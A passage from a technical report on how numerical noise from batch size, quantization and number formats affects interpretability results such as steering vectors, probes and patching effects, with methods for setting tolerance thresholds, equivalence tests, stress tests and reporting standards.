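| All three | −1.0 (−2.6 to 0.7) | −1.7 (−6.7 to 3.3) |

The pooled 8-bit interval lies within the 3-point margin that Bhandari and Wade set in advance for calling the accuracy losses from steering equivalent. The 4-bit interval does not, so that comparison remains undecided. They treat both results as descriptive because the planned analysis needs more behaviours and a fourth model. Mistral's apparent advantage at 4 bits is partly an artefact, because quantization alone had cut its accuracy from 54% to 35%, which left less for steering to damage.

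Comparing models at a matched effect hides changes in α*, the steering strength needed to produce that effect. For the quantized versions, α* was between 0.74 and 1.12 times the 16-bit value, and quantization did not consistently raise or lower it. The results therefore support steering a quantized model after tuning α on it, but provide less evidence about whether the 16-bit α can be reused.

Steering towards longer reasoning made answers gradually longer, until they ran on towards the 2,048-token limit and finally broke down. Steering towards shorter reasoning cut their length by at most 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the output abruptly became empty. The curves and collapse points were broadly the same at all three precisions. But the tested doses were far apart, so the experiment could have missed a small shift in a collapse point.

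The collapse also made the matched-effect method unreliable. Empty answers counted as the largest effect, so many target levels fell at the doses where the collapse occurred. The average measured loss was 53 points where at least 30% of generations failed at a neighbouring dose, and 8 points where fewer than 5% did. Bhandari and Wade then excluded doses with more than 10% failures, which cut the standard deviation of Qwen's α* across samples from 18 to 8. They recommend monitoring the failure rate, because the median over successful answers can look smooth until the collapse.

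Makarov used a vector or map from the original model on a quantized one without recomputing it, a test that Bhandari and Wade had left for later work. Quantization shifted the average activations of the texts by 2% to 3% at 8 bits and 7% to 11% at 4 bits. Recomputing the plain vector at 4 bits moved it by 11% to 13% of its length. Makarov estimates that this 4-bit shift is 0.7 to 1.5 times the variation from choosing entirely new training texts.

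Makarov compared transferred and recomputed versions only at 4 bits. For the plain vector and two of the three maps, none of the 18 comparisons showed a significant difference in toxicity after correction for multiple tests. The lack of significant differences doesn't prove the two versions equivalent, but the 95% intervals limit any extra toxicity from transfer to 14% of the toxicity that remains when the plain vector steers the original model. In Granite at strength 3, average toxicity is 0.213 without steering and 0.050 with the plain vector, so the limit is 0.007.

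The recomputed version of the third map produced significantly more toxic output than the transferred one in four of six comparisons. This may have little to do with quantization, because maps of that design move by 12% to 29% when Makarov changes only the random seed used to fit them.

### What fixed shifts say about serving noise

Makarov's 4-bit shift of 7% to 11% is much larger than the serving noise of about 1% in single bf16 activations, and averaging over a text, as Makarov did, would reduce that noise further. If a steering vector still lowers average toxicity after the 4-bit shift, the smaller random shift from serving noise is unlikely to undo that result in a dense model. Makarov's test is the more relevant of the two because it kept the steering strength α fixed, and nobody retunes α for each batch on a server.

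But a quantized model has the same altered weights in every run, so these studies do not show how much two runs of one model differ, including how many individual texts change with the batch size or how often a dose near a sharp change in outcome works in one batch and fails in another. The comparison also may not hold for mixture-of-experts models, where rounding can change which experts the model uses.

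There seems to be no published steering experiment that changes only the batch size. The nearest evidence comes from *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, which remarks that vLLM's optimisations cause some numerical instability in long reasoning texts (up to 24,576 tokens in that study). The researchers therefore repeated their experiments with several variants of the names in the task. A steering scale of 4/5 improved results slightly more on average, but they preferred 2/3 because its effect was more stable across the variants. These repetitions don't separate the effect of rounding from the effect of changing the names.

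A direct test would run the same prompts at two batch sizes, with and without the steering vector. The unsteered runs would show how many texts change because of batch size alone, and any further changes in the steered runs would come from the intervention. Testing one dose on a flat stretch of the curve and another near a collapse would show whether the curve's slope predicts the difference.

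## How to set a tolerance threshold

A single limit on how far activations may move would be too strict for some conclusions and too lax for others, because the effect of noise also depends on its direction and on the margin of the decision. For example, noise that flips only 0.14% of Khatri's probe classifications can still reverse the ranking of two weak attention heads.

A single tolerance threshold doesn't suit every model. Karvonen and colleagues describe TOPLOC, an earlier method for checking which model a provider runs. TOPLOC applies the same activation threshold to all models and fails to catch small changes such as quantization.

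### Element-wise checks and error bounds

Programmers often compare two arrays with PyTorch's function assert_close. It passes only if every entry satisfies

|actual − expected| ≤ atol + rtol × |expected|

PyTorch sets default values for each format. In a blog post, drisspg (2025) compared the relative tolerances with the largest relative error of a single rounding and found no clear reason for the ratios:

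| Format | rtol | atol | rtol divided by the largest rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 0.0000013 | 0.00001 | 22 |
| fp16 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 2 |
| bf16 | 0.016 | 0.00001 | 4 |

These defaults are useful for testing whether a new kernel computes the right function, but not for testing whether a conclusion holds. When Khatri changed the batch size, the typical entry of a Llama activation moved by three bf16 steps, or 1.2% to 2.3% of its value. Many entries would therefore exceed the 1.6% limit and fail the check, even though nearly all the probe verdicts stayed the same. The same limit can also be too loose, since it allows a logit of 20.3 to change by 0.32, which is eight times a patching effect of 0.04.

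Floating-point theory gives limits with a clearer justification. If u is the largest relative error of one rounding, the error in a sum of n numbers x_i is at most

(n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × Σ|x_i|

For 4,096 numbers in fp32, the error bound multiplies the sum by 0.00024. A probabilistic version of the bound multiplies it by about 4u√(n − 1), or 0.000015, and holds at least 99.93% of the time if the rounding errors behave randomly.

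*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such limits protect a model's answer. It describes a system for checking outsourced computations and simulates a dishonest provider that alters the result of every operation as much as the limits allow, to change the model's prediction. Under the worst-case limits, the attack succeeded against the language model BERT-large in 15% to 59% of cases, depending on how far behind the target class started. Under the probabilistic limits, it never succeeded against BERT-large but changed up to 2.4% of Qwen3-8B's predictions. A correct bound on rounding error can therefore be loose enough to permit a different answer.

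Limits based on measured errors worked better than theoretical bounds. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model in fp32 on four types of GPU and recorded percentiles of the error in each operation for every pair of GPUs. They set the limits by taking the largest value over all pairs and inputs and multiplying it by a safety factor of 3. In transformers, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. No attack succeeded against the measured limits, even when the limits were set to three times their normal size. But these limits still apply to single operations, and the attacks tested whether someone could change a prediction, not whether a weak patching effect is real.

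### From the conclusion to the threshold

A researcher can avoid guessing at an acceptable distance by measuring how much the final result moves. The margin then comes from the conclusion:

| Conclusion | Final statistic | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags this request | Probe score | Distance from the alarm threshold |
| The probe is at least 90% accurate | Accuracy | Accuracy minus 90% |
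| The latent is off at this token | Input to the latent | Distance from its switching point |
| Head A matters more than head B | Effect of A minus effect of B | Distance from zero |
| Steering lowers toxicity | Change in average toxicity | Distance from zero |

The procedure has five steps:

1. State the conclusion as a decision that one number settles. "This layer represents sentiment" is too vague, but "a linear probe at this layer is at least 90% accurate" is not. A conventional cutoff, such as Duan's correlation of 0.9, is part of the decision, so repeat the analysis with nearby values.
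2. Process the same tokens in every set-up that the conclusion should cover, including the batch sizes, GPUs and formats in use, and add an fp32 run as a reference. Repeating one set-up usually returns identical numbers and shows nothing about the noise.
3. Compute the final statistic separately in each run. If the analysis fits a probe or selects components, decide whether the claim is about one fitted probe or about the whole method, and repeat the fitting only in the second case.
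4. Compare the spread of the statistic with the margin. Keep the differences between batch sizes apart from the differences between formats or GPUs, which are fixed shifts.
5. Accept the conclusion, average over more data, raise the precision or withdraw the claim.

Averaging is the right response if the result varies between batch sizes or texts but doesn't shift consistently in one direction. If bf16 runs give similar results to each other but differ from fp32, only higher precision helps. Bergson's diagnostic for gradients starts with the settings that should take less compute. It replaces the optimised attention kernel, then switches to fp32 with TF32 multiplication, and uses full fp32 only if gradients still depend on the batch. Higher precision doesn't always take longer. For a model with 160 million parameters, fp32 with TF32 took 27 seconds, compared with 31 in bf16.

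If the result is still within the noise in fp32, the researcher can often make a weaker claim instead. For example, the claim that 40 particular heads have effects below 0.05 logits may hold in every run even if the order of those heads changes.

### Standard deviation, percentile or maximum

The noise floor needs a definition, because repeat runs give a whole distribution of differences. The scores that Karvonen and colleagues published for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the choice matters. They cover about 400,000 tokens, with the provider and the verifier using the same set-up, and measure by how much the verifier's choice of token beat the provider's:

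| Summary of the scores | Measured | Normal distribution with the same standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Exceeded by 1 token in 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Exceeded by 1 token in 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.15 |
| Exceeded by 1 token in 100,000 | 4.28 | 0.17 |

One token in 10,000 has a score more than 48 standard deviations above zero. The standard deviation works well for judging an average over many examples, where rare large errors have little weight, but it can badly understate the risk to a single decision.

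A high percentile is better for decisions that a system makes many times, because it directly gives the rate at which noise exceeds the floor. But estimating it takes a lot of data. With 1,000 comparisons, the 99.9th percentile depends on the one or two largest values, and even with 10,000, only ten values lie above it.

The maximum requires no assumption about the distribution, but it grows with the number of comparisons. If the noise is normal, the largest of 10 differences is typically 1.8 standard deviations from zero, the largest of 1,000 is 3.4, and the largest of 10,000 is 4.0. A study can therefore report a lower noise floor by making fewer comparisons, so it has to state their number along with the maximum. Multiplying the maximum by a safety factor partly compensates for too few comparisons. Yavuz's rule, for example, uses three times the largest discrepancy.

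The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single run, so a report should specify which of the two it uses for the floor. A standard deviation estimated from n runs has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 35% for five runs and 24% for ten.

### Cutoffs for thousands of components

Three standard deviations is a common cutoff for calling an effect real. Normal noise exceeds it in either direction 0.27% of the time. That is acceptable for one planned comparison, but a study that patches 10,000 components makes 10,000 comparisons. If none of the components had any effect, noise alone would still produce

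10,000 × 0.0027 = 27 false hits

To keep the chance of even one false hit at 5%, the researcher can divide 5% by the number of comparisons. For 10,000 components, the false-hit rate for each is then 0.0005%, which corresponds to 4.6 standard deviations. This correction works even if the comparisons are not independent.

| Number of comparisons | False hits expected at 3 standard deviations | Corrected cutoff, in standard deviations |
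|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 27 | 4.6 |
| 79,000 (the edges of Gemma-2-2B) | 213 | 5.0 |

The corrected cutoffs assume that the researcher knows the standard deviation. If each component's standard deviation is estimated from only five runs, some estimates will be far too small by chance. A cutoff of three estimated standard deviations then produces about 400 false hits among 10,000 components instead of 27, and the corrected cutoff rises from 4.6 to 33 standard deviations. Pooling the estimates from components with similar noise avoids most of this problem.

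The noise must also follow a normal distribution out to events as rare as one in 200,000, and the noise in the token scores above does not. A researcher can check this more directly by measuring all 10,000 effects in two set-ups and subtracting one set of results from the other. The real effects cancel, so the differences contain only noise. The researcher can then count how many differences exceed the cutoff, after multiplying the cutoff by √2 because each difference contains the noise of two runs. Any error that both set-ups share also cancels, so one set-up should use fp32.

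A looser cutoff is fine for a shortlist. If 500 components exceed three standard deviations and noise accounts for about 27 of them, roughly 5% of the list are false positives, and a second measurement in fp32 can remove them.

### Equivalence tests

Researchers often support a claim of stability by reporting no significant difference between two set-ups. This is weak evidence, because a small or noisy experiment rarely finds a significant difference even when a large one exists. An equivalence test instead assumes that the difference is too large until the data show otherwise. The researcher chooses the largest change δ that would leave the conclusion intact, then tests two hypotheses, that the true change is −δ or lower and that it is +δ or higher. Rejecting both at the 5% level shows that the change lies between these limits. In practice, the researcher checks whether the whole 90% confidence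 interval is inside ±δ.

Suppose that a change of one point in accuracy would be harmless:

| 90% interval for the change in accuracy | Test for a difference | Test for equivalence within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| −4 to 5 points | Not significant | Undecided |
| −0.3 to 0.4 points | Not significant | Equivalent |
| 0.1 to 0.5 points | Significant | Equivalent |
| 1.5 to 3 points | Significant | Not equivalent |

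Researchers should set the tolerance threshold δ before seeing the data, based on the conclusion the result is meant to support. If a paper claims that a probe on one layer is 3 points more accurate than a probe on another, a δ of 3 points is too large, because a shift of 2.9 points would be within tolerance but would almost erase the difference.

Bhandari and Wade used this test with a δ of 3 points in their steering study, and none of the six comparisons within a single model established equivalence. Their power analysis had predicted that one model's data would have almost no chance of passing at realistic sample sizes, so they planned to pool data from several models.

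Running both set-ups on the same examples makes the test much more sensitive than using separate samples. If a fraction f of n verdicts changes, about equally in each direction, the change in accuracy has a standard error of about √(f/n). With 1,000 examples and 2.8% of verdicts changed, the 90% interval is ±0.9 points. With two separate samples of 1,000 examples at 90% accuracy, it would be ±2.2 points.

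A claim about individual verdicts, which can change while accuracy stays the same, needs an upper limit on the flip rate instead.

### When no verdict flips

Observing no flips does not show that the flip rate is zero. If each verdict flips with probability p, the chance of seeing none among n independent verdicts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still plausible:

p ≈ 3/n

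If none of 1,000 verdicts flips, the true flip rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The same bound applies to the false-alarm rate of Yao and colleagues' system, which raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs per model.

The formula assumes that verdicts are independent, but they aren't when the same texts are reused. Khatri's fp32 comparison found no flips in 201,960 verdicts, which would put the flip rate below 0.0015% if they were independent. But the verdicts come from only 1,870 texts, each reused across three models, three types of probe, three pairs of batch sizes and four token positions. If a text far from one probe's boundary tends to be far from the others, the evidence is closer to 1,870 independent verdicts, which would only put the rate below 0.16%. Neither bound applies to batch sizes that use other kernels.

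When flips are rare, measuring margins is more efficient than counting flips. The flip-rate formula for probes, p(0) × mean |w·δ|, can estimate a rate of one in a million from a few thousand texts if the density of scores stays smooth near the boundary.

### Stress tests with measured noise

A stress test measures how much more noise a conclusion can tolerate. The researcher adds noise that resembles serving noise, increases it, and records the level at which the conclusion fails.

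To give the noise realistic directions, the researcher can take it straight from recorded activations. For each of m texts, let

d_i = (h_i in run A − h_i in run B) / ‖h_i in run A‖

where the two runs differ in batch size. The test then replaces each activation h with

h′ = h + k × ‖h‖ × (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m) / √m

The z values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The resulting noise has the same covariance as the recorded differences, and generating it doesn't require building a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. At k = 1, the noise is as large as the difference between two real runs. The researcher repeats the analysis at k = 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and reports the value of k at which the conclusion fails in, say, 5% of draws.

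Rounding noise in bf16 is about eight times that in fp16, so a conclusion that fails at k = 4 under fp16 noise will probably not hold in bf16. A factor of 1.5 gives little reassurance in any format, because the test adds noise at one layer while real runs also differ in later layers. Very large factors can also mislead, because some small models amplify weak noise more than strong noise, as Tarawneh found for Pythia-70M.

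A weighted sum of many recorded differences smooths out rare large jumps. To keep those jumps, the researcher can instead add one randomly chosen recorded difference with a random sign. A fixed shift needs a separate test, in which the researcher adds the average difference between two formats or GPUs to every activation.

### Tools that randomise rounding

Monte Carlo arithmetic disturbs the calculation itself instead of its result. A program runs many times with small random changes to its floating-point operations, and the spread of the answers shows how sensitive they are to rounding. EDF's *Verrou*, a tool for ordinary compiled programs, switches the rounding direction at random in every operation. If the answers have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the number of reliable decimal digits is about

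s = −log₁₀(σ / |μ|)

A patching effect of 0.30 logits with a standard deviation of 0.008 has 1.6 reliable digits. For an effect of 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.072, the calculated number of reliable digits is negative, so even the sign of the effect is unreliable.

*Fuzzy PyTorch* (Gonzalez-Pepe, Akhaddar and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to neural networks. A stable estimate typically takes ten or more runs, and Verrou slows each one by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Fuzzy PyTorch is 5 to 60 times faster than Verrou. In a model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech, accuracy and similar scores were stable to about six digits, as in ordinary runs, but the class probabilities behind them were stable to only about four. The difference disappeared when the most probable class was chosen. In a network that labels regions of brain scans, some internal activations were highly unstable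 while the output hardly changed, because the unstable activations belonged to the background outside the brain.

These tools are good at finding the step in an analysis that loses precision, but they do not measure serving noise. Fuzzy PyTorch runs only on CPUs, the largest model it was tested on had 341 million parameters, and the experiments perturbed fp32 arithmetic, not bf16 sums on a GPU. Gonzalez-Pepe and colleagues also had to leave exponentials, logarithms and the selection of the largest entry unperturbed, because random rounding made their results wrong. A researcher studying a large model will learn more from real runs at several batch sizes.

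### How inference verification sets its limits

Companies that check whether a provider runs the promised model must also ignore harmless noise while still noticing a cheaper model. To set the limit for DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues generate text on several set-ups they consider honest, average the token scores over batches, and judge each detector at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Before averaging, they cap extreme scores, for example at the 99.9th percentile, so that a few tokens do not dominate. For some changes, a well-chosen cap reduced the number of tokens needed for detection more than fivefold.

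The choice of which set-ups to accept as honest matters as much as the statistics, because a tolerance that covers more set-ups is less sensitive to real changes. For the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues decided that the difference between Hugging Face and vLLM was too large to count as noise, and left Hugging Face out. Even so, combining A100 and H200 GPUs made the accepted range so wide that 10,000 tokens did not reveal a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. When provider and verifier used the same hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. Interpretability researchers make the same choice when they decide which GPUs and inference engines a conclusion should cover.

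Karvonen and colleagues also suggest a simpler practical rule, which is to disturb one reference set-up deliberately, for example with 8-bit attention values, and accept anything that differs from the reference by less than the disturbed version does. An interpretability study of a dense model could use this as a quick test.

A score can fall outside the limit for reasons other than arithmetic. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, two of the three with the highest scores were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. Comparing the exact input tokens should therefore come before any numerical comparison.

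### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that attention head A contributes more than head B to a model's answers. The final statistic is the average effect of patching A minus that of patching B, over 100 prompts. The margin is how far this difference is from zero. The numbers below are invented but realistic.

| Set-up | Effect of A minus effect of B, in logits |
|---|---|
| bf16, batch of 1 | 0.131 |
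| bf16, batch of 4 | 0.112 |
| bf16, batch of 16 | 0.124 |
| bf16, batch of 64 | 0.117 |
| bf16, batch of 16, another GPU type | 0.109 |
| fp32, batch of 16 | 0.106 |

The four bf16 runs on the first GPU have a mean of 0.121 and a standard deviation s of 0.0083. A further run at a new batch size should fall, with 95% probability, within

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

For n = 4 runs, t is 3.18, which gives 0.121 ± 0.030, or 0.091 to 0.151. The fp32 result is 0.015 below the bf16 mean, so the bf16 runs probably share an error that averaging will not remove. If another GPU had an equal error in the opposite direction, its range would be 0.061 to 0.121. Head A would still be ahead, so the claim passes.

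The choice of prompts also adds uncertainty. If it gives the fp32 result a standard error of 0.03 logits, the 95% interval for A's lead is about 0.05 to 0.17. The whole interval is above zero, so the order of the heads still holds, but it includes values below 0.1, so the researcher can't claim that A leads by at least 0.1 logits. Higher numerical precision would not change this, because most of the uncertainty comes from the prompts. If the lead stayed at 0.106, the researcher would need about 6,800 prompts to show that it exceeds 0.1.

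The researcher then runs a stress test to set a tolerance that others can use. Activations recorded at two batch sizes differ by a median of 1%. The researcher scales noise of that size by a factor k and adds it to the layer that feeds the heads. The patched and unpatched runs get the same noise, since they would share a batch. Suppose the order of A and B reverses in 5% of draws at k = 5.5, a distance of 5.5%. Dividing that distance by a safety factor of 3, like the one Yao and colleagues use, gives a tolerance of 1.8%.

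The paper can now report that A exceeds B by 0.106 logits in fp32 and by 0.109 to 0.131 in five bf16 set-ups. It can add that the order should hold for serving noise up to a relative L2 distance of 1.8% at that layer. A reader whose server differs from the reference by 1.3% can rely on the order, but one whose server differs by 5% should repeat the measurement. The tolerance applies only to these two heads and to noise with similar directions, so it doesn't cover quantized weights or a third head.

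### Variation from data and seeds

One objection to all this work is that different prompts or random seeds change results far more than rounding does. For claims about averages, the objection is often right. Independent sources of variation add in squares:

total² = data² + seed² + rounding²

In the worked example, the prompts alone give an uncertainty of 0.030, and a rounding error of 0.008 raises it to only 0.031. A researcher with a limited budget should usually spend it on more prompts rather than on reducing rounding error.

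The argument fails when the data and seed are fixed, as they are each time a deployed monitor handles a request. It is also weaker for comparisons between two versions of an analysis on the same prompts, because the variation between prompts mostly cancels but the rounding error does not.

Rounding error can also differ systematically between the groups being compared. If a script processes harmful prompts in batches of 4 and harmless ones in batches of 64, any fixed numerical difference between the two batch sizes becomes a difference between the classes, and more data will make it more statistically significant. Karvonen and colleagues saw a mild version of this when some of their classifiers slightly exceeded chance on set-ups that should have been indistinguishable, because they had picked up small, consistent differences between GPU types. Mixing both classes in every batch prevents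 this problem.

Khatri cites earlier work in which nondeterministic arithmetic alone caused about as much variation between trained models as changing the seed, presumably because small differences grow over many updates. Rounding variation in training therefore can't be assumed to be smaller than seed variation, and both need to be measured. *Uncertain but Useful* (2025) does this by training one brain-imaging network with randomised rounding and again with 15 different seeds, using the seed variation as a baseline for the rounding variation. Khatri's probe study lacks such a baseline.

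### What to report

A paper that draws conclusions from activations should report:

- the model revision, the number formats of the weights and the computation, the serving engine and its version, and the attention kernel
- the type and number of GPUs, the batch sizes and the padding
- precision settings that are easy to overlook, such as TF32, which PyTorch turns off by default for matrix multiplication but on for convolutions, and 16-bit intermediate sums
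- whether the activations come from the prompt, from generation or from re-encoded text
- the final statistic in every set-up, including fp32, and not just the distance between activations
- the definition of the noise floor, the number of repeat runs, and whether the floor describes one run or a difference between two
- the number of components tested and the cutoff
- the share of individual decisions that changed, which Khatri recommends reporting instead of accuracy alone
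- the factor at which the conclusion failed the stress test

A provider that supplies activations knows more about the serving system than its users do. It should supply the exact token IDs with every set of activations, confirm that all values are finite, and announce changes of kernel, engine or GPU. For mixture-of-experts models, it should also include the router's expert selections.

The most useful addition would be a calibration set of activations for a few hundred fixed texts, computed at several batch sizes and in fp32. Users could then compute w·δ for their own probes, count switches in their own sparse autoencoders, and run the stress test without access to the server. The provider would have to regenerate the set whenever the system changes.

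Users can check later activations against their own copy of an open model without receiving full vectors. Karvonen and colleagues multiply each activation by a random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few and roughly preserves the distances between activations. With eight numbers per token, about four tokens were enough to detect 8-bit attention values in Llama 3.1 8B. A match shows that the activations came from the expected model and format, but each user still has to decide how much of the remaining noise is acceptable for a particular conclusion.
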